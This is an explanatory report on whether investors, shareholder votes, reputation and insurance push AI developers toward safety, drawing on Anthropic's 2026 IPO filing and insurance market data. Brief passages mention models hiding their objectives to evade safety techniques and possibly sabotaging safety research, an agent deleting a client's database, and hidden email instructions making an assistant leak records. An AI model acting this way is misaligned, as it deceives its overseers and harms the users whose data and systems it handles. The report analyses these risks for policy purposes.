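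This could change as founders leave. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust would then matter much more. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They might still be good at standing up to a chief executive, since that takes independence more than knowledge of neural networks.

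Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that people who buy the public shares generally won't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". They can't easily enforce the trust agreement either. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that a group of outside shareholders must hold 10% of the relevant votes for a year before it can sue, and must keep them throughout the case. At Anthropic's valuation, that stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

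For most releases, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger already posed by competitors' models. This check is sensible because a company racing its competitors will find that argument tempting.

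Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before every launch, to see whether the company could afford it. Anthropic probably could, since it had over $100 billion in cash before the IPO and revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter. If a delay cost it a tenth of a quarter's revenue, it would lose $1.7 billion, less than 2% of its cash. A much longer pause would be harder, because Anthropic's computing commitments average about $45 billion a year whether or not it has a new model to sell.

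### What Anthropic told investors about danger

In the filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own staff share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to sell shares. They include several specific admissions:

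- Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in later models.
- Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- Criminals could use the models for cyberattacks, and misuse in biology could do even greater harm.
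- The dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule.

These warnings also protect Anthropic legally. American law lets investors sue over important facts that a company misstates or leaves out when it sells shares, and an investor who was told about a danger will struggle to claim they were misled about it. The threat of such lawsuits encourages the company to disclose risks, but doesn't require it to reduce them.

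Disclosure to investors quickly brought out a significant fact that a private developer could have kept to itself. In its first amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. In a further amendment on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

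Critics think Anthropic's IPO filing gives investors the wrong emphasis. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it says little about the risks to everyone else. It focuses on investors because securities law protects people who buy shares. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and plays down its willingness to pay for safety. He also reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. A shareholder who believes this has a financial reason to want Anthropic to automate its research as fast as possible, which many of its safety staff fear.

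### Did safety make Anthropic more valuable?

Morningstar, an investment research firm, judged that Anthropic has a "narrow moat", an advantage that should protect its profits for about ten years. Khan (2026), in *Chasing New Frontiers*, lists the company's training in safety and alignment as one of three main sources of this advantage. But when the company's shares began trading, Khan (2026), in *Anthropic*, told investors to focus on adoption, capabilities and how much of the value from AI the company can capture.

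In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes called models that go rogue a real investment risk, because they could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. He also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow releases or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models. His scoring system for AI companies has no safety category and gives governance a weight of 20%. He feared that Anthropic's governance score might fall from 8.0 to 5.5 once investors saw the details, which would lower its overall score by only half a point out of ten.

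In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026), the valuation expert Aswath Damodaran sorts the disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing into revenue growth, profitability, reinvestment and risk, with no heading for safety. Analysts seem to consider safety only when it affects sales, lawsuits or launch dates.

Some saw Anthropic's commitment to a public mission as a drawback. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal duties might lead some investors to discount the stock. Hawthorne (2026), in *Anthropic*, warned that these duties may limit shareholders' returns, and added that the unusual share structure makes the company ineligible for some major indexes. Funds that track those indexes won't buy the shares, which slightly reduces demand.

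Investors didn't penalize Anthropic much, if at all, for concerns about safety. Jacob Coxon's resignation two months before the share sale had drawn enormous attention, and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that, according to the Financial Times, Britain's AI Security Institute hadn't been given access to one new Claude model before its release. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range and at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The valuation was below the $2 trillion that Anthropic had reportedly hoped for, but its slowing revenue growth is enough to explain the difference.

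The shares rose 17% on the first day, so nobody could detect a 1% effect from safety, even though 1% of the company's value is $15 billion. The best alternative is to compare developers with different safety records. In June 2026 Rolfes put xAI's value at 78 times its annual revenue, against 26 to 34 times for OpenAI and 20.5 times for Anthropic. If investors demanded a large discount for poor safety, we would expect the opposite order. This comparison is weak because xAI's figure came from its merger with SpaceX, when Musk controlled both companies. But SpaceX, which by then included xAI, went on to raise $75 billion from the public. Investors may have been buying mainly rockets and satellites, in which case xAI got its capital without having to persuade anyone that it was careful.

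Investors are not demanding voting rights in return for their money. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, which gives investors little reason to insist on voting rights.

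### What shareholder proposals can do

A shareholder in an American company can ask the others to vote on a proposal, such as one asking the board to report on the risks of AI. Most proposals aren't binding, but directors who ignore a large vote in favor may face opposition when they next stand for election.

Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its shareholder votes reflect what investors want fairly well. In December 2023, about 21% of votes supported a proposal for a report on AI and misinformation. A year later, about 36% supported a proposal for a report on how the company obtains data to train AI. These are substantial minorities, but neither proposal was about catastrophic risk. Investors may have backed the second mostly because they feared copyright lawsuits.

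The same support would be a much smaller share of the vote at Meta. If everyone votes and Zuckerberg votes his 61% against a proposal, it can get at most 39%. Support from 36% of the other shareholders would amount to 14% of the total vote. At Alphabet, where the founders hold about 51% of the votes, it would amount to about 18%. A failed vote can still embarrass a company, but directors who depend on the founder for their seats have little to fear from it.

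Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has no such majority, so outside shareholders could in principle win a vote there. They would first have to get a proposal onto the ballot. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, announced that for the coming season of annual meetings it would mostly stop reviewing companies' reasons for leaving proposals out. This made it easier for companies to exclude proposals, though shareholders can still challenge an exclusion in court.

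### Share prices after a company does harm

Economists measure how much investors care about misconduct with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then calculate the abnormal return on the day the news comes out:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly the share follows the market. An invented company worth $50 billion has an a of zero and a b of 1. On the day its pollution becomes public, the market falls 1% and its shares fall 3%. The abnormal return is −2%, a loss of $1 billion.

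Part of that loss reflects the fines, damages and clean-up costs that investors expect the company to pay. If these later come to $950 million, only the remaining $50 million can reflect lost reputation, meaning the cost of customers, staff or lenders dealing with the company on worse terms.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. The companies lost significant market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with bigger penalties lost more. The paper concludes that companies are disciplined mostly by the law and very little by reputation.

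Fraud against investors has a very different effect from pollution. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. This makes sense because lenders will charge a company more if they learn that it lies about its accounts, while a polluter's customers can still buy the same steel.

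In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Mayer and Polo studied British financial firms that regulators had punished. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when a firm had wronged its customers or investors, but the researchers found no such loss when the victims were third parties.

This suggests that an AI developer should worry about its reputation if its agent deletes customers' files, but mainly about the courts if its model helps a stranger attack a hospital. If the courts are unlikely to make it pay for the attack, its share price may hardly move. The evidence comes from other industries and mostly concerns ordinary violations, so a disaster that killed thousands could well affect a company differently. Governments might close it, and its staff and customers might leave in disgust. Anthropic may also have more reputation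 to lose than a steel company, since analysts count safety as part of its brand.

Evidence from AI itself mostly concerns embarrassing products. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement, though the error hurt nobody outside the company. Microsoft had just announced an AI search engine, and investors probably feared that Google was falling behind, so Alphabet may have concluded that it should hurry. OpenAI was not publicly traded when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it had no public share price that could fall.

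Anthropic's listing will make such studies easier, but they will remain difficult for xAI, which made up about a fifth of the combined company's value when it merged with SpaceX. If a scandal destroyed 10% of xAI's value, SpaceX's shares would fall by about 2%, which is hard to distinguish from a normal daily drop.

### Investors who own the whole market

Many shareholders in AI developers also own shares across the rest of the economy, whereas economic models of the AI race assume that each developer cares about its own profits. A pension fund that holds a little of every listed company is a "universal owner", and it loses money when one of its companies harms the others. The legal scholar Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that such investors should therefore press oil companies to cut emissions, even at the expense of those companies' profits. By the same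 argument, they should press AI developers to reduce risks to the other companies they own.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $500 million by skipping a test, which creates a 0.1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion. If 60% of it falls on other listed companies, a fund that owns 8% of every company gains $40 million from the skipped test and loses $96 million. It should want the test. In general, a universal owner prefers the safer choice when

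f × H > G

where H is the expected harm, f is the share of it that falls on companies the fund owns, and G is the extra profit from taking the risk. The size of the fund's stake cancels out. An investor who owns only the developer would count just the G.

The argument is stronger when safety measures delay a developer, because a fund that also owns the developer's competitors gets back much of what the developer loses to them. Universal owners could therefore want all developers to slow down together, much like the common rule in Gan's model. However, if shareholders arranged such an agreement among competitors, it might break antitrust law.

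In practice, universal owners have done little of this, for several reasons. One is that a portfolio's value doesn't reflect deaths, fear, damage to public institutions or losses to people who own no shares. If only 20% of the harm in the example fell on listed companies, the fund would gain from skipping the test. A fund that expects AI to raise profits across the whole economy also has a reason to want it sooner.

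The managers who vote a fund's shares have weak incentives too. An index fund might charge 0.03% a year. If its manager saved the fund $96 million by spending months persuading the developer to run the test, the manager's fees would rise by about $29,000 a year. Roberto Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) makes related objections, including that managers who sacrifice one company for the others may breach their duties to clients who own only that company.

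Universal owners also lack votes where they need them most. They could help to swing a vote at Microsoft or Amazon, but not at Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, where founders have the deciding vote, and they can't buy shares in a developer that hasn't listed. A founder with most of his fortune in one AI company bears far less of the harm to other companies than a pension fund does.

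## What insurers cover, exclude and require

An insurer can influence an AI developer by raising the price of a policy, requiring safety practices or refusing to sell. These measures only matter if the developer wants the insurance, and so far frontier developers seem to have bought little compared with what they could lose. Most recent activity has been in insurance for businesses that use AI.

### The policies a business already has

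A company usually buys several liability policies, each for a different kind of claim. Insurers wrote most of them without AI in mind.

| Policy | Usual claims | How AI could lead to one |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Physical injury, property damage, and wrongs such as libel | An AI-written manual leaves out a warning, and a machine injures someone |
| Technology errors and omissions | A technology product or service fails and costs a client money | A coding agent deletes a client's database |
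| Cyber | Break-ins, stolen data, extortion | Hidden instructions in an email make an AI assistant leak customers' records |
| Directors and officers | Lawsuits over how a company's leaders ran it or what they told investors | A chief executive exaggerates what the company's AI can do |

If a policy doesn't mention AI, it may cover losses caused by AI simply because it doesn't exclude them. Insurers call this "silent AI", after "silent cyber", the hacking losses they unexpectedly had to pay under policies that never mentioned hacking. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover usually depends on what the victim is suing for, not on the technology. For example, older applicants rejected by a hiring tool have an employment claim, but if the same tool leaks their details, the claim probably belongs under the cyber policy.

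Silent cover creates almost no pressure for safety, because an insurer that hasn't asked how its customers use AI will charge careful and careless ones the same.

### How far the exclusions reach

Insurers have begun to end silent cover, often by excluding AI. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions:

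- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (libel, for example) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). If an engineer uses a chatbot to draft the manual in the table, then checks and approves it, the insurer could still argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over how much such wording covers.

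Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley filed what the trade calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. Such exclusions can apply to claims arising from any use, development or deployment of AI, which might include much ordinary office work. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged Berkley's wording to exclude 39 of the threats and Verisk's only three, but they counted a threat as excluded by Verisk's forms only if the public wording directly captured it. A court could easily read those forms more widely.

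AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia also filed AI exclusions in 2025 and 2026. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 American states by the middle of 2026, or about 48 per state. One insurer can account for dozens of these records by filing in every state. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton that insurers don't necessarily add the exclusions they file to customers' policies. The number of businesses that have lost cover is therefore much less certain than the number of filings.

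Cyber insurance has changed the least. Fenwick says many insurers still treat AI as a new way to commit familiar crimes, and some have confirmed in writing that they cover deepfake fraud.

An insurer that excludes AI losses has no money at stake in how safe the AI is, so it has no reason to inspect the AI. The customer bears the loss instead, and may then take more care or try to pass the cost on to the developer.

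### Insurance for users and insurance for developers

When a hospital's insurer excludes AI from coverage, the pressure falls first on the hospital. It reaches the developer only if the hospital uses less AI or demands something in return for using it, such as an indemnity.

Indemnities can move an uninsured loss back to the developer. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover losses with no maximum amount. An uncapped indemnity can still cover only a few kinds of claim. Leung and colleagues describe developers' indemnities as narrow, because no developer will accept open-ended liability for everything its customers do with a model. A customer such as a hospital that wants protection against other kinds of AI failure has to find an insurer willing to sell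 it.

### The specialist policies

Leung and colleagues found 14 products that openly cover some AI losses. These are some of the best-known ones:

| Seller | What it advertises | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Backing for a guarantee that an AI product will perform as promised | On sale since 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and failures of AI agents | Limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
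| AIUC | Liability for AI agents | Limit of $50 million, tied to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Coalition | Help in responding to deepfakes | Added to a cyber policy |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | Launched in March 2026 |

AIUC's insurance product comes closest to regulation by insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, has requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An outside auditor checks the company's controls, and testers regularly try to make its AI product misbehave. The requirements on society include preventing people from using the AI product to carry out cyberattacks or cause catastrophes, which a hospital's purchasing department probably wouldn't ask about.

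But the company seeking the certificate usually sells an AI agent, often built on another company's model. Suppose a firm sells a customer-service agent that runs on Claude, and the agent fails a test because hidden instructions can hijack it. The firm might add a filter, restrict the agent's permissions or switch to a rival model. Anthropic would lose sales only if the firm switched, and a rival developer could win that business with a model that resists hijacking better, whatever the developer's other safety practices.

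None of the 14 products is advertised as cover for a frontier developer's core model, and none covers the combined losses if one widely used model failed many insurers' customers at once. The limits are also too low to be of much interest to a frontier developer, since Anthropic takes in $50 million in about six and a half hours at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

Leung and colleagues worked from public material, mainly marketing, and counted a threat as covered if the seller named it. They warn that counting from the contract wording alone would give a much lower total. Armilla and AIUC have been selling these policies for less than two policy years, and no seller has published figures showing how its losses develop over time, so there is no good evidence yet that products that pass the tests cause fewer losses.

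Insurance cover doesn't closely match the harms people report. A companion study by the same group examined 3,054 AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident. The data may explain part of the mismatch, since a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news. Insurers may also prefer to cover drift because they can measure it.

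Many specialist sellers, including Armilla and AIUC, are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while an insurer supplies the capital. The agent chooses the tests but may lose much less from a bad decision than the insurer does. Some contracts reduce this problem by tying the agent's pay to later losses, and an agent whose policies lose money will eventually struggle to find backers. Still, the argument that insurers inspect carefully because their own money is at risk applies less directly to these agents.

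### What OpenAI and Anthropic can claim

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*), but one person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. The head of cyber risk at Aon, the insurance broker that helped OpenAI arrange the policy, said insurers didn't yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models. EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that losses could be extremely high.

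Anthropic's IPO filing of October 2026 warned investors that the company's insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the liabilities that AI incidents could create, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

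Anthropic has already had one large loss that insurance didn't fully cover, its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. The settlement was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover. Because it involved piracy, it provides little evidence of how insurers would treat an accident, but it shows that a developer can keep operating after a loss this large.

The filing also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. The increase may have little to do with safety, because selling shares to the public gives more people a reason to sue a company's directors. In principle, though, this insurance could put unusual pressure on a board. Delaware law lets a company repay its directors for many kinds of claim, but generally not for settlements of lawsuits brought on the company's own behalf, so directors rely on insurance for those. If their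 insurer added an absolute AI exclusion, they might have to pay personally after a disaster, which would give even directors chosen by a founder a reason to ask about testing.

For the company itself, the possible savings on premiums are small. At the highest rate that insurers mentioned to Trout, a $300 million policy would cost $30 million a year. A 25% discount would save $7.5 million, much less than the cost of a month of extra testing in the earlier example, even when the rival was a year behind. The premium term in the adoption condition, P, is therefore unlikely to change the decision on its own.

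Insurers have in effect refused OpenAI and Anthropic most of the cover they might want, but neither stopped building frontier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI considered setting aside some of the about $60 billion it had raised from investors. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI also considered setting up its own captive insurer, which would give no outsider the power to refuse cover for an unsafe model. Anthropic raised a record sum from investors within weeks of telling them that its insurance might not be enough.

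The shortage of cover limits the risk that insurance will make developers careless, because they will have to pay for most of their own disasters. But they would bear those losses without insurers too, so insurers haven't added any pressure for safety.

### What cyber insurers did about security

Cyber insurance is a useful test of whether insurers improve safety, because it has existed since the late 1990s and, like AI insurance, covers a technical risk that changes quickly. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, 2025) treats cyber insurance as a warning to people who expect insurers to make AI safe.

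Early cyber insurers did little to reward good security. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined more than 200 policies filed with American state regulators. Insurers asked applicants about their security, but the most common factor in the price was the company's size, measured by revenue or assets. Some insurers had so little data that they based their prices on what competitors charged. A firm that spent heavily on security might therefore have saved little on its premium.

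Ransomware changed this. Around 2020 and 2021 criminals increasingly encrypted companies' files and demanded large payments, and insurers' losses rose sharply. According to the broker Marsh, American cyber insurance prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers also reduced how much they would pay for ransomware, and many began to insist on particular controls:

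- multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login
- backups that an intruder can't reach from the company's network
- software that watches each computer for signs of an attack

Companies that had put off the required security measures for years adopted them to keep their cover. Insurers that are losing money can change what firms do when those firms need the insurance. It is much harder to show how far the requirements reduced attacks, since criminals adapt and many firms would have improved their security anyway. The analytics company Chainalysis counted about $1.1 billion in ransom payments in 2023, a record at the time, although many of the victims had no insurance.

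Insurers' checks were often superficial, commonly relying on a form in which the customer said whether it had each control. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, a customer that had said it used multifactor authentication and then suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had used it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy and Travelers avoided paying, but it had checked the answer only after the attack. Marsh McLennan (2023) found that multifactor authentication works well only when a firm uses it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data, so an insurer learns very little from a simple yes on a form.

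Insurers also struggled to learn from their losses. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often took charge after a breach and discouraged investigators from writing a full report, because the victims' lawyers might obtain it. The insurer could then pay for an attack without learning which failure had allowed it. An AI developer that expects lawsuits would have the same reason to put little in writing after an accident.

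Cyber insurance prices began to fall in 2023, after losses eased and competition returned. In a competitive market, an insurer that requires an expensive control may lose the customer to one that doesn't. CSIS concludes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification needed to control risk.

### The case for expecting better with AI

Supporters of insurance can reply that the critics are describing an older market. Carrier Management (2026) reports that cyber insurers are starting to actively monitor their customers and partner with security firms, because AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use by attackers. An insurer that scans a customer's systems throughout the year depends less on what the customer wrote on a form.

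An insurer of frontier AI developers could also afford more thorough inspections. A small business might pay $10,000 a year for cyber insurance, so an insurer can't spend $50,000 inspecting it. If a frontier developer paid $30 million, the insurer could spend $3 million on a team of specialists and have 90% of the premium left. This largely answers the objection about superficial checks, but the developer would still have to give the specialists access, and at present it can go without the policy.

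The specialists would also need to check different things. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them (92%) and would have helped only partly in the other 28. She classified the incidents herself and sells an alternative, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. The overall finding still seems plausible. Multifactor authentication, for example, can establish who is logging in, but not whether an AI system's answer is accurate or its action permitted.

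Protecting model weights from theft is an exception, since many of the controls that cyber insurers know best would help. But the insurer's interest is still narrower than the public's. A typical cyber policy pays for costs such as investigating a break-in, restoring systems and notifying the people whose data leaked. It doesn't usually cover the value of stolen trade secrets, let alone the damage thieves later do with a stolen model. An insurer could therefore reasonably put more effort into protecting a developer's customer records than its model weights.

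## Can reputation and insurance price catastrophic risk?

Pricing a risk means making whoever creates it pay for the harm that others can expect from it. If a factory's spills do $1 million of damage a year and the owner has to pay for it, the owner will spend $500,000 a year on a filter that stops the spills. Reputation and insurance can both price risk this way, but neither can make a company lose more than it is worth, and an AI catastrophe could do far more damage than that.

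### The most a developer can lose

Let p be the chance of a disaster in a given year, L the loss it would cause and A the value of the developer responsible. On average, society expects to lose pL a year. The developer expects to lose at most

p × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two sums. If L is smaller than A, a court could in principle make the developer pay for everything. If L is larger, the developer goes bankrupt after losing A, and the victims bear the rest. The developer is judgment-proof for that part of the loss, so it has no financial reason to prevent it. If it expects the government to rescue it, it has even less than A at stake.

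The same cap applies to losses from a damaged reputation. If every customer left after a disaster, the developer's shareholders would lose the full value of their shares, but no more. The two penalties also overlap, because a boycott can't add to shareholders' losses once damages have bankrupted the company.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cause $1 trillion in losses, of which the developer could pay at most $20 billion. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year for society and $20 million a year for the developer. A safety practice that halves the probability is worth $500 million a year to society but only $10 million a year to the developer. A developer that cares only about profit would therefore refuse to pay $11 million a year for it.

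Insurance hardly changes this. If the developer is insured for up to $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay out $1 million a year, which is the fair premium before expenses and profit. Halving p lowers that premium by $0.5 million.

There is a small effect in the other direction. If an accident bankrupts a company, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims. This makes precautions effectively cheaper for the company, but Trout notes that the discount matters little when the accident is unlikely. In the example, it is a tenth of a cent per dollar.

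### Richer developers have more to lose

Anthropic's value now exceeds the figure in the example. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in May. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower figure at the same share price, so the two valuations must be based on different share counts, but both exceed $1 trillion.

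The table shows how much each developer would gain per year by halving p from 0.1%. The larger loss, $16 trillion, is an estimate that Friedman cites for what COVID-19 cost the United States. The 2025 valuations come from Trout.

| Who gains | Value | If the loss is $1 trillion | If the loss is $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 2025 | $6 billion | $3 million | $3 million |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | $60 billion | $30 million | $30 million |
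| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $483 million | $483 million |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | $500 million | $875 million |
| Society | – | $500 million | $8 billion |

If courts would make Anthropic pay in full for a $1 trillion loss, its financial incentive to prevent that loss would now match society's. It should be willing to spend up to $500 million a year to halve the risk, which would cover almost three months of extra testing in the earlier example with a close rival.

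For a loss the size of COVID-19's, Anthropic would still gain only 11% of what society would. Suppose it could earn an extra $5 billion by launching a model early, but doing so doubled p to 0.2% that year. Anthropic's expected loss would rise by $1.75 billion, so it would launch, even though society's expected loss would rise by $16 billion. The possible loss may also grow with the company, since more capable models make a developer richer and could do more damage.

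Victims of a disaster couldn't collect anything close to Anthropic's $1.75 trillion market value, because a share price mostly reflects future profits, which would probably vanish afterward. The company's cash, including what it raised in the share sale, would cover less than a fifth of a $1 trillion loss. Its shareholders could still lose the full $1.75 trillion, and that potential loss gives the company a reason to take care.

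The owner of a lagging developer may have less at stake than its wealth suggests. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, according to The Straits Times. But courts usually don't make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, so a parent that keeps its AI business legally separate may be able to limit its liability to that business's value.

Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when they can't pay for the damage. One study, by Judson Boomhower, examined a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond or buy insurance. The rule drove out some small firms with poor environmental records, and environmental outcomes improved. But Trout no longer sees inability to pay as the main problem at the largest AI developers, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies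 had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. They probably wouldn't. A company's inability to pay matters more at a small developer like Mistral, which failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

### Why private cover stops at about $20 billion

Trout bases the ceiling of about $20 billion per company on the largest cover insurers now sell. The biggest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions, and a few companies hold several of them.

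American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion more than they owe. Trout calculates from their premiums that they would have to pay $30–45 trillion if every policyholder claimed the maximum. They can cover their policies because only a few policyholders have a large loss in any one year. A single $1 trillion claim would use about nine tenths of their surplus, leaving little for hurricanes and car crashes.

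Even a $20 billion policy wouldn't change the example much. Halving p would lower its fair premium by $10 million a year, so the developer would gain $20 million in total from a practice worth $500 million to society.

### When every customer claims at once

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100 million because of AI. It expects ten claims a year, or $1 billion. If the losses are independent, it will get more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years on average, so $2 billion will almost always cover a year's claims.

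If all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and a flaw in it harms either all of them or none, the insurer still expects $1 billion of claims a year on average. But it will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion of claims in the other. With $2 billion in hand, it can pay only 2% of those claims. Insurers normally spread risk by signing up more customers, but here that would only increase the claims in the bad year.

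Losses usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If n customers face equal risks, the variance of the average loss per customer is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ² is the variance of one customer's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses. If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards nothing as n grows. If ρ is 0.1, it never falls below a tenth of σ², so a million customers spread the risk no better than ten independent ones would.

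Cyber insurers have survived losses of this kind so far. Trout reports that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion and the 2024 CrowdStrike software failure cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and neither seriously disrupted the market. But most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, so these insurers did not cover the worst of the risk.

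An insurer of frontier developers would have too few customers to spread the risk, even if their accidents were independent. It couldn't rely on saving up premiums over time, because at the fair premium of $20 million a year, it would need 1,000 years to save enough for one $20 billion claim, so it would have to start with the money. An insurer also can't lose more than it has, so it has little reason to care how far a disaster's damage would exceed the amount that would bankrupt it. This is one reason regulators make insurers hold capital in reserve.

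### Too little history

Insurers normally estimate the chance of a loss from past claims. Five developers operating for four years provide 20 developer-years of experience. If none has caused a catastrophe, an insurer can be 95% confident only that a developer's yearly chance of causing one is below about 14%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe.

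A reputation based on past accidents has the same weakness. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% at a careful developer and 0.2% at a careless one, 99% of careful developers and 98% of careless ones will have a clean record after ten years.

Experts disagree too much about the risk for insurers to base premiums on their estimates. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, while one in ten gave at least 25%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton now puts the chance above 50%. A premium based on Hinton's figure would be more than ten times as high as one based on the survey median.

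Insurers can't wait for the first catastrophic claim to set a price, so they have to work out how a disaster might happen and estimate the chance of each step. This costs more than pricing from past claims and involves a lot of guesswork.

Until insurers can do that well, they charge for their own uncertainty. Insurers mentioned premiums of 6–10% of the limit to Trout, which is 60 to 100 times the fair premium if the chance of a full claim is 0.1%. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05–0.5% of the limit. A developer that becomes safer won't save much of this money unless it can convince the insurer that it is safer.

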